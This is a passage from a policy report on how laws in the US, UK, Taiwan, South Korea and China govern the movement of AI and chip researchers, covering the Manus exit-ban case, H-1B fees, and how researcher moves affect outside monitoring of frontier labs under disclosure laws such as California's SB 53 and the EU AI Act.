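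A programme legally counts as malign only if its sponsor is in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or is on a US government list. The programme must also reward the researcher for doing something improper or accepting terms that the law considers abusive, such as hiding the post from a US employer, passing on intellectual property without permission, or signing a contract that is almost impossible to end. Attending a conference in China or writing a paper with Chinese colleagues does not normally count.

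The law targets part-time posts like the one Charles Lieber held at Wuhan. It has little effect on a professor who gives up American grants and moves to Tsinghua full time, or on company researchers who have no federal grant to lose. It might push some researchers with part-time posts to move permanently, because they can no longer hold a Chinese post and keep their American grants.

### Non-compete clauses

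A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining or starting a competitor for some time after leaving. California law voids these clauses in nearly all employment contracts, so a researcher can leave a San Francisco lab and immediately join a competitor in any country. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law still apply.

British courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some of its staff in Britain, and paid them during that period.

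A one-year non-compete lasts longer than the average gap between American and Chinese models, so competitors might have worked out many of a researcher's secret methods by the time it ends, though the researcher's judgment would stay useful for longer. But a British court would struggle to enforce the non-compete against an institute in Beijing or Riyadh, and it would also keep the researcher from joining a London start-up. In late 2025 the British government asked for views on limiting or banning non-competes.

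### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea have stricter rules because their economies depend on a few chip and electronics companies, and foreign competitors want to hire those companies' engineers.

Under a 2022 law, people in Taiwan who work on "national core key technologies" with substantial government funding need official approval to visit mainland China, both during the work and for three years after they leave it. Going without approval can bring a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (about $60,000 to $310,000). The government's first list, published in December 2023, named 22 technologies, including the manufacture of more advanced chips. The rule does not cover an engineer whose employer pays for all the research.

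Taiwan also takes action against recruiters. Chinese companies need permission to operate there, and some have hired engineers through front companies to avoid seeking it. In March 2025, investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies suspected of illegal recruitment, including SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

South Korea relies more on employment contracts. Under another 2022 law, companies in strategic industries can designate key staff and sign agreements with them that limit moves to foreign competitors. A company that fears a leak can ask the government for records of when those staff entered and left the country. Anyone who illegally takes a "national core technology" abroad faces at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won (about $4.5 million).

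South Korean courts enforce non-compete agreements, but slowly. In February 2024, a Seoul court ordered a former SK Hynix memory-chip specialist to stop working for the American company Micron or pay 10 million won (about $7,500) a day. The specialist had left SK Hynix in July 2022 with a two-year non-compete, so only about five months of it remained when the court ruled.

Both systems focus mostly on chips and other hardware, so they would have little effect on someone who trains language models. Similar systems for AI would also be hard to create. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a government can identify the engineers who know how to make them, but far more organisations train large models, and many of them publish their methods.

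### Two researchers leave a California lab

Suppose two senior researchers at a lab in California accept full-time jobs at the Beijing Academy of AI, a government-backed institute. One is a US citizen, and the other is a Chinese citizen on an H-1B work visa. In March 2025 the United States put the academy on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send it anything the export rules cover, including unpublished technology they could send to most other places without one.

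| Action | US citizen | Chinese citizen on a work visa |
|---|---|---|
| Resign and take an ordinary research job | Lawful | Lawful |
| Use general skills and published methods | Lawful | Lawful |
| Share the old lab's secret methods | Forbidden without the lab's consent, and also needs a licence | The same |
| Copy the old lab's files or model weights without permission | Forbidden | Forbidden |
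| Help train a model that the researcher knows is for Chinese military intelligence | Needs a licence, which BIS normally refuses | Needs a licence while in the United States, but not for the work itself after leaving |
| Join a "malign" talent programme while working on a US federal grant | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A US citizen faces more restrictions than a Chinese citizen after moving to Beijing, although public debate is mostly about Chinese researchers going home. The Chinese citizen faces more before moving, because a US lab may need a licence to show controlled technology to a foreign employee. A Chinese citizen with a green card would count as a US person and have to follow the same rules in Beijing as a US citizen until the green card lapsed.

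Fewer rules would apply if both went to the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which is not on the Entity List. Neither the AI-training policy nor the law on talent programmes normally covers work for the Emirati government. They still could not take their former lab's secrets. The American would also have to be careful about moving from language models to the institute's military research, because US persons need a licence to help develop missiles in the UAE.

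These rules are difficult to enforce in either city. US officials can see that a researcher has changed jobs and may detect a large download, but they are unlikely to know what the researcher tells colleagues in person.

### Visas, green cards and research funding

Countries can also try to make researchers want to stay. Most Chinese researchers in the United States first came as graduate students, so they need a work visa to stay after their degree.

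The usual US work visa is the H-1B, which an employer has to request and the government mostly allocates by lottery. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers coming from abroad. Judge Leo Sorokin ruled against the fee in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*), and an appeals court refused to suspend his ruling in July (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). But another federal court had upheld the fee, and that case is also under appeal (Littler, *Appellate Court Pauses $100,000 H-1B Fee Policy*).

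In September 2026 Trump extended the policy for a year even though the courts had blocked it. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) relays the administration's evidence that it had worked:

- Applications for new H-1B visas at US consulates fell by 97%.
- Large IT outsourcing companies entered 2,055 people in the latest lottery, down from 24,946.
- The share of entries from people with American master's degrees or doctorates rose from 45.1% to 66.1%.

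The last figure could be good news for AI labs, because fewer entries from outsourcing companies leave more visas for people with advanced degrees. But a new lottery that favours higher-paid jobs started at the same time and probably explains part of the change. The fall in consular applications also suggests that the fee deterred nearly everyone it applied to, possibly including some AI researchers.

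The proposed replacement would affect graduates of American universities much more than the earlier fee, which did not apply to students who switched to an H-1B without leaving the country. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge employers $103,265 for every new H-1B worker chosen through the lottery, including people already in the United States. McKenzie reported for the American Institute of Physics that companies would have to pay, but universities and non-profit or government research organisations would not. The administration is also considering a $100,000 fee for the permits that let foreign graduates work temporarily after their degrees, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026).

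A frontier lab could easily pay the H-1B fee. For a junior researcher earning $350,000, the fee is about 30% of one year's pay, or roughly 10% of pay over the visa's first three years. A start-up that pays $120,000 would have to spend nearly another year's salary. The fee would hurt small companies and new graduates most, and some of those graduates would later have become senior researchers.

Well-known researchers can often avoid the H-1B by applying for an O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability that has no lottery. Still, KrASIA reported that a Chinese doctoral student in Texas said O-1 holders "should be OK" but was not sure what Trump would do.

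A green card offers more security, because its holder can change employers freely and is no longer a foreign person under the deemed-export rule. But US law limits people born in any one country to about 7% of each year's green cards for workers and their families, so applicants born in China or India often wait for years. Giving AI researchers a faster route would probably keep more of them in the US than any of the restrictions above.

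Research funding matters most to academics. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American computer science research, by more than half. Congress kept most of the money, but a young professor who needs five years of funding to build a group may still prefer a country where the budget is more predictable.

China tries to keep its researchers with money as well as travel restrictions. Its AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares, as Stan noted.

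Retention rates suggest that good jobs matter more than legal barriers. Europe kept 60% of its top AI researchers in 2025, although employers in many European countries can enforce non-competes. The United States kept 89%, and its largest AI cluster is in a state that bans non-competes. This comparison can't prove much, because the United States also has more large AI companies and higher pay, but those advantages are how a country attracts researchers.

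### Do restrictions keep researchers or drive them away?

Critics of restrictions argue that the United States gains much more from foreign researchers than it loses when some leave. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the study of returning researchers, told KrASIA that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research. He found it "very difficult to imagine" that the country could lose as much through theft. Most Chinese researchers want to stay, but treating them as suspects can make them leave, as many scientists did during the China Initiative.

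The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen is the best-known example. Qian had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, but in 1950 US officials accused him of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to go to China, they kept him in the United States for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955 and went on to lead China's missile programme. The delay probably made some of his technical knowledge less useful, but he could still train engineers and run a large project.

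Supporters of restrictions reply that American universities and companies are training their own competitors, such as Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot. The low return rate may also rise. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance told the same reporter, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too."

The 2022 US chip rule is the best evidence these countries have that restrictions can work, since it removed experienced Americans from Chinese factories within days. But those factories depended on people who knew their complex foreign machines well. DeepSeek's mostly home-grown team suggests that a similar rule for AI would do less damage.

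By a rough calculation, a restriction could easily backfire. By the earlier estimates, about 60 NeurIPS authors return from the United States to China each year, and about 3,700 authors with first degrees from China work in the United States. A rule that prevented half of the returns would keep 30 researchers a year. If it also led an extra 1% of the 3,700 to leave, the United States would lose 37 others.

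Some researchers matter far more than others, so keeping one future founder might be worth losing dozens of average researchers. But the government would have to know in advance which ones to keep, and when Yang left the United States, he was a recent graduate who had not yet founded Moonshot.

A government can also protect information while welcoming the people who produce it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends both easier immigration for AI scientists and stronger defences against insiders who might steal model weights.

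## How does China restrict the travel of its own AI researchers?

China can stop its own researchers at the border, which democracies rarely do. Since 15 September 2026, its ministries have had explicit power to bar citizens from leaving if they break technology-export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. According to anonymous sources, leading AI staff at some private companies also need official approval before any trip abroad.

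These controls probably keep a few senior people from moving. They also give Chinese researchers abroad a reason to hesitate to return. No good measurements of either effect exist yet.

### From officials to private AI staff

Most Chinese citizens can travel freely. But senior officials and state executives with access to confidential information have long faced limits on personal trips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). In 2023, during a campaign against foreign influence, China tightened the limits for civil servants and employees of state-linked enterprises. Academics have also faced passport holds for years, according to Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026). An AI professor at a state university could therefore have faced travel limits well before China applied them to private companies.

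Reports of travel restrictions on AI staff at private companies began in early 2025. In February, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained there. In March, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports.

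The practice seems to have become more formal since. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that government agencies had begun requiring people in advanced AI work at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before going abroad. The restrictions cover start-up founders, researchers and executives, but it is unclear whether officials choose them by seniority or by role. There are no public figures on how many trips officials refuse.

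A researcher at Alibaba has no published list of technologies to check before travelling, unlike someone subject to Taiwan's approval rule for visits to mainland China.

Needing approval to travel is different from being under an exit ban, as *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026) explains for public officials. An official who travels without the employer's permission, or keeps a passport the employer should be holding, has generally broken an internal rule. Border officers enforce a ban only after a competent authority has imposed one and notified them. If the same applies at private companies, a researcher who left without approval might get through passport control but could later lose their job or face a formal ban.

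### What the 2026 regulation allows

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the new exit and entry regulation on 29 June 2026 and published it on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Most of its 19 articles are unrelated to AI and cover travel warnings, visa fraud and the agencies that help people with travel documents.

Article 4 gives three reasons for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving. The table follows the unofficial translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

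| Reason | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's home province once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | 6 months to 3 years after the person returns to China |
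| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Ministry of Commerce or another State Council department | No limit given |

The technology rule matters most for AI researchers. As written, it requires both a violation and a possible danger, so skill alone is not grounds for stopping someone from leaving. Song and Guan, who write for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that the authorities are not allowed to stop people solely because of their occupation or employer. They also say that the regulation creates no general system of exit approvals. The approvals that Bloomberg's sources described must therefore have some other basis.

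A researcher could break these rules even without copying files. China's list of restricted technologies has included some AI techniques, such as recommendation algorithms, since 2020. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether remote access or even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. They list AI among the fields that need particular care, and say companies should review cases where employees join overseas competitors. If a conversation does count, a detailed answer in a job interview might be a violation, and Article 4 does not require a court to find a violation first.

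Under Article 3, travellers must give true reasons for their trips, and immigration officers can ask for documents and electronic data to check those reasons. An engineer who claims to be going on holiday but has arranged an interview at Google could be refused permission to leave for the false statement alone.

Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a ban must give the person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to challenge it. The authority can withhold notice that might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Since the technology rule is about security, officials could use that exception often, and some people might learn of a ban only at the airport. Those who do get notice can usually sue the ministry or ask it to reconsider, but neither route looks promising if the ministry cites national security.

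### How new is the power?

Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of the Taiwanese government's Mainland Affairs Council, said the rules "legalize" border practices that previously had no legal basis. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for trade-security information, similarly thinks Article 4 provides a clear basis for exit bans on national-security grounds, even when nobody has broken a specific export law.

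An older law already provided much of that basis. The Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since July 2013 and reproduced in CECC's *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), lets State Council departments stop any citizen from leaving if the departure may endanger national security or interests. Unlike the new technology rule, it does not require a violation, so officials can still use it when they can't prove one.

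The new regulation lists technology as a reason to restrict travel, gives the Ministry of Commerce a clear role and sets out how to notify people. Song and Guan think this makes border control more predictable. Their law firm is in Beijing and has little room to be more critical, but they have a point about the notice requirement, which gives some people a document they can challenge.

### Beijing's reasons and its critics' fears

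The government's stated aims are to standardise border management, protect travellers' lawful rights and safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). An official explanation, which the brokerage Webull reposted in translation, says some citizens have gone abroad and illegally transferred technology. It also mentions people who leave under false pretences to work in online fraud or gambling.

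The new rules frightened many ordinary people. According to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), one Beijing resident felt no panic until social media filled with warnings about 15 September. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, replied that the measures target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers.

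Critics worry about how officials will use such loose wording. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that the authorities can define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily, and that outsiders will learn their real scope only from cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). The advocacy group Human Rights in China is more concerned about how the wording applies to conduct abroad, which embassies and provincial governments would judge (HRIC, 2026).

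There seem to be no public reports yet of an AI researcher being stopped under the new rules. This is weak evidence that officials are showing restraint, because the rules are less than three months old, officials can keep a ban quiet, and a researcher who wants a ban lifted has good reason not to talk to journalists. The rules may also work without any bans, if researchers cancel trips or turn down foreign jobs to avoid trouble.

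### The Manus case

The clearest known case, that of Manus, began before the regulation existed. Manus is an AI agent, a program that browses the internet and carries out tasks. Its developer, the start-up Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In summer 2025 the start-up became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion and said the start-up would close its remaining Chinese operations.

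In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would check whether Manus's sale to Meta complied with the rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment. The founders lived in Singapore, where Chinese officials could not easily reach them. But in March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and then told them that they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. They could still travel within the country, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026). The reports rely on anonymous sources and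 describe a regulatory review, not a criminal charge.

In April the NDRC announced that China had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. The one-sentence order gave no explanation and referred to the Manus "project" rather than to any company. The law firm O'Melveny takes this as a sign that moving a company's headquarters abroad offers no protection if its founders, core technology or research remain connected to China.

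Meta complied, and in early June it cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems (*Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, The Business Times, 2026). The founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back (*Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, Stan, 2026). By September Manus was independent again under its original founders (*Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, TechNode, 2026). It is not publicly known whether Xiao and Ji can now leave China.

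It is hard to say how much the exit ban contributed to this outcome. China had limited legal power over a Singaporean company and an American buyer, so having the two founders in Beijing must have helped. But Meta also sells a great deal of advertising to Chinese companies, so it had its own reasons to avoid a fight.

Neither undoing the sale nor putting up a firewall could erase what the two companies' engineers had learned from one another in the about five months since December. But Meta lost the company and its founders, and other buyers will now worry about any start-up whose key people have to visit China. Dylan Loh of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University (NTU) thought that was the purpose. In NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026), Loh said Beijing wanted to signal that it would act against leaks of talent, data and capital in AI.

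### Do private researchers now work for the state?

Travel controls make private AI companies more state-linked, if state links are judged by how much the state can compel a company and its staff to do. A senior engineer at DeepSeek now reportedly needs much the same permission to travel as an executive at a state company.

The travel controls give the state some control over the people at these companies but much less over their research, and they don't give it an employer's other powers. Liang Wenfeng still decides what DeepSeek works on, and an engineer there can resign and join Tencent, since that doesn't require leaving China. But officials can influence researchers without openly using their power over travel, because someone who hopes to visit a child at a foreign university has a reason to keep them happy.

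### Do the controls keep researchers in or put them off returning?

Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, according to Nusca.

A rough calculation suggests that China's travel controls could keep more researchers in the country than they deter from returning. By the earlier estimates, about 60 NeurIPS authors return to China from the United States each year. If fear of losing the freedom to travel deterred one in five, China would lose 12 of them. About 10,400 authors work in China, so the controls would make up for that loss if they kept one in 870 from leaving. The American calculation came out the other way because the United States could lose thousands of Chinese researchers and has few departures to prevent.

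Most Chinese researchers who settle abroad leave as students, before the controls on senior staff apply to them. The controls may even encourage them to leave, because a doctoral student who expects to need permission to travel in ten years has a reason to go now and stay away. The returnees China would most like to attract are also the ones most likely to face restrictions once they arrive. An approval system also makes it much harder to combine a post in China with a job abroad.

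Article 4 covers only Chinese citizens, and China does not recognise dual nationality, so a researcher who becomes an American citizen before moving back falls outside it. But China can still stop foreigners from leaving in some circumstances, such as when they are suspects in a criminal case. The researcher would also remain subject to American rules on US persons while working in Beijing.

### Conferences and safety talks

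The restrictions will probably not disrupt ordinary conferences much. A NeurIPS paper has several authors, and a student can present it if the laboratory's director cannot travel. But senior researchers who stay home miss the informal conversations where they find out what others have tried and sometimes get offered a job. Officials who fear poaching may consider that loss acceptable.

Talks about AI safety depend more on particular people. Only a few researchers know how a leading Chinese lab tests its models, and they are the most likely to need approval to travel. The Wall Street Journal reported that Liang declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, though it is not clear that officials told him to. The government may gladly approve travel to meetings it supports, but it would then have a say in who speaks for China's private labs. Researchers who do go may also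 avoid technical detail, even about how to make a model safer, if they fear that a conversation could count as an illegal transfer of technology.

Foreign researchers can travel to China instead. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists, held two of its first four gatherings there. But visitors worry about being detained. In June 2026 the Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan province. The American government called the detention wrongful, while the Chinese government said Min Zin was suspected of breaking Chinese law. An evaluator from Britain's AI Security Institute who knows the weaknesses of unreleased American models might reasonably prefer to meet in Singapore, but the Chinese participants would need permission to go there.

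## Do these moves make frontier AI harder to monitor?

A researcher's move makes frontier AI harder to monitor when the new lab publishes less than the old one, or has to report less about what it is building. Many state-linked labs publish more than the American companies some of their recruits leave, so a move can also make monitoring easier. Monitoring suffers most when a researcher joins a lab that releases nothing, sells nothing abroad and can stop its staff from speaking.

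When a group of specialists all stop publishing, it can be a warning sign that they have been hired for a secret project. But most people who stop publishing do so for ordinary reasons.

### How outsiders judge a lab

Outsiders piece together a lab's capability from several kinds of evidence, and each has a weakness.

| Signal | What outsiders can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model releases | What a model can do now | The lab may have a better one that it keeps private |
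| Papers | Methods, and the names of the people who use them | Employers can delay or forbid publication |
| Outside evaluations | Dangerous abilities, from someone other than the developer | Testing an unreleased model needs the lab's consent |
| Chip purchases | Roughly how large a model the lab could train | The lab can rent chips or buy through middlemen |
| Job adverts | What the lab wants to build next | Adverts can be vague, and the lab may never fill the post |
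| Career profiles | Who has moved, and what they know | People can delete a profile or stop updating it |
| Staff who speak out | Problems that the lab would not publish | Contracts, laws and fear keep people quiet |

American companies are also hard to monitor. In September 2026, a group of campaigning organisations told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what companies' unreleased models can do, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories wanted binding rules, so they had a reason to put the point strongly, but the leading companies do keep their best models and training methods private for long periods.

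When a researcher leaves one of those companies for MBZUAI, their work probably becomes easier to monitor, because the university published the training data and recipes for K2 Think V2. Moving to a Chinese state university often has the same effect, because professors there need publications to advance.

Outsiders can test DeepSeek's open models but learn little about what it has not released. A researcher who moves there from OpenAI leaves a company that lets Britain's AI Security Institute test some models before release.

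At a military or intelligence laboratory, nearly all the signals weaken together. Papers and releases may stop, and the lab may tell its staff to remove their online profiles. Chip purchases are the main exception, because the number of chips a lab needs doesn't depend on who works there. But these purchases are also harder to track if the chips are made in the lab's own country, because they need no foreign export licence and cross no border.

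Career records were already incomplete. Ma and Yang could not trace most NeurIPS authors, and the Qiming talent programme keeps its recruits' names secret.

These moves probably weaken monitoring most by reducing what outsiders learn from staff who speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

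Kokotajlo could talk to journalists, and his company cared about its reputation. An employee of a Chinese state institute who spoke to journalists might be prosecuted under state-secrets law or lose permission to travel. A foreign employee in the Gulf might have to leave the country. Even in California, the pressure on employees can be hard to judge from outside. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and gave another reason, which she denies.

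### Which disclosure duties still apply?

Disclosure laws mostly bind developers, so the effect of a researcher's move on monitoring depends on whether the new lab has disclosure duties of its own. That depends mostly on where the lab sells its models. The table shows whether three kinds of lab are likely to have these duties. In the second column, "domestic" means American for the American laws and European for the EU laws.

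| Law or bill | Domestic state lab | Foreign state lab that sells nothing abroad | Sovereign-owned company that sells abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Federal labs largely exempt | No, in practice | Probably, if it sells in California |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if it puts a general-purpose model on the market | No | Yes, if it sells in the EU |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Unclear | Probably not | Yes, if it does business in the US |
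| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Unclear | Probably not | Probably, if it releases models in the US |

Which rules apply to a lab also depends on how much compute it uses to train its models. California's law and the FRONTIER Act start at 10^26 calculations, while the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six calculations per parameter per token. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10^24 calculations, less than half the EU threshold and about one twenty-sixth of California's.

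If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, a lab with 4,000 chips, the number Humain used for its Arabic model, would reach the EU threshold in about ten weeks and California's in two years. A lab with 200,000 such chips would pass California's in about two weeks. So the American thresholds would not cover most of what the smaller state-linked labs can train today, but they would cover Humain if it built the data centres it plans and trained its own large models there.

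#### California

SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains, or starts to train, a model above the threshold, according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). "Person" normally covers companies, including state-owned ones. American courts often presume that it does not cover governments, so a ministry's own laboratory might argue that the law does not apply to it.

California's law has no exemption for foreign developers, but the state can hardly enforce it against an institute in Beijing with no office, customers or assets in California. It could more easily enforce the law against a foreign government's company that sells to Californians, because US courts can generally hear claims about a foreign state's commercial activity in the country.

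The heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including the revenue of any controlling owner and that owner's other businesses. Humain would meet that threshold because of PIF's revenue, even if its own sales were tiny. It would have to publish a safety framework, send officials regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is too small to matter to a sovereign wealth fund.

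The law mostly does not cover federal projects. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A researcher who moved from a San Francisco company to a secret American government project could therefore become as hard to track as one who moved to Beijing.

Much of the information stays with officials. The law exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public-records requests, and the public gets only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Developers can also black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets or national security.

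Even so, California's law has influence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance worldwide. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how states kept passing AI laws while the Trump administration was trying to remove rules it considered burdensome.

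#### California's protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the law's support for internal reporting and its requirement that companies tell employees their rights.

But the special protection covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify. Other employees have California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, but as Sayidali and colleagues point out, the risks that worried the 13 signatories in 2024 were not illegal.

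The law also limits whom a protected employee can tell. Permitted recipients include California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not journalists, foreign regulators or the public.

If a safety researcher leaves OpenAI for a Saudi employer in Riyadh that does not operate in California, SB 53 does not protect them against that employer. The law could apply if the researcher instead joined MBZUAI's laboratory in Sunnyvale, but only if the university had trained a model above the law's threshold.

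#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers any provider, including a public authority, that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Humain would therefore have duties under the Act if it sold such a model in France, as would a French public institute. A developer outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there, which gives European officials someone to contact.

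The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. It also excludes systems and models built solely for scientific research, and most development work before a product reaches the market. So a European government could recruit a team from Mistral to build a system for its intelligence service, and the Act's disclosure duties would not apply to that system. If the same team also sold a general-purpose model to businesses, the Act would cover that model.

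European whistleblower rules are broader than California's in two respects. They protect people in both public and private jobs who report breaches of the AI Act, and they cover former staff. But they give little help to someone in Beijing whose employer has no business in Europe.

#### The American bills

Three main frontier AI bills were before Congress in early December 2026, and all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None has become law.

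The July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a large enough model. That would include a state-owned company that sells to Americans, but probably not a Chinese institute that deals only with its own government, because US law normally uses the phrase for trade that involves the United States.

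The draft would also make large developers disclose their owners, which would help outsiders identify state links. A privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more, or who did so in the past five years. A publicly traded one would only have to name anyone with at least half. Applied to three of the companies in this report's opening examples, the rule would work unevenly:

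- Humain would have to name both PIF and Aramco.
- DeepSeek, if the rule covered it, would have to name the vehicle that holds 17.3% of its shares. It might not have to name the state investors inside, whose combined share is a little under 5%.
- SpaceX, which owns xAI, would not have to name Humain or PIF, because it is publicly traded and neither holds anywhere near half.

The July draft lets a developer delay its public report on a model that it supplies confidentially for security reasons, as long as officials get the report on time. That would keep a secret government contract out of public view without hiding it from the regulator. The draft would also have stopped states from imposing certain new duties, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) listed California's law among those targeted. Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger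 state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a lab that never releases one in the United States would presumably have nothing to submit. The SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. Its sponsors describe it as a minimum standard that states could exceed, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

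Of the three, the SAFE AI Act would give American officials the most information about work that never reaches customers. But no American law can put an evaluator inside a Beijing lab without China's agreement, so the bill would widen the gap between what officials know about American labs and about foreign ones. Hashim and colleagues also note that most of the bill would take 18 months to start.

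### Georgy Flyorov and the silent journals

Where no disclosure law applies, outsiders can still learn something from what researchers stop doing. The best-known example comes from the Second World War.

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without anything hitting them. By early 1942 Flyorov was serving in the air force near Voronezh, where the university library still had foreign physics journals. He looked for responses to the discovery and found none. He also noticed that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

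Flyorov concluded that their work had become secret because they were trying to build a bomb. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942, urging him to start a Soviet project, and Igor Kurchatov was leading one by the following year. Soviet spies had already sent Moscow reports on the British research, so the letter was not the only cause.

The inference from the missing papers was strong because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, with nearly 100 papers within about a year of its discovery. Flyorov also knew the field well enough to know whose papers should have been there. American physicists had agreed to hold back their fission papers, which protected their results but revealed that the project existed.

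Flyorov could not tell from the silence how large the project was, how far it had got or what design its scientists preferred. The silence could also have had an innocent explanation, because many physicists had left their usual research to work on radar. People remember Flyorov because he guessed right, while nobody keeps track of scientists who wrongly suspected a bomb because of a gap in a journal.

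### How many false alarms would such a test produce?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 20,000 AI researchers who normally publish, and 20 of them join a hidden project. An analyst flags everyone who stops publishing and lets their online profile go out of date. This test flags 80% of the people in the project and 2% of everyone else.

1. The test flags 0.80 × 20 = 16 members of the project.
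2. It also flags 0.02 × 19,980, or about 400, other people.
3. Only 16 of the 416 alarms are true, which is about 4%.

A person the test flags is therefore much more likely to have had a baby, changed fields or joined a company that discourages publishing than to be a member. A flag raises the probability of membership about 38-fold, but only from one in 1,000 to about 38 in 1,000.

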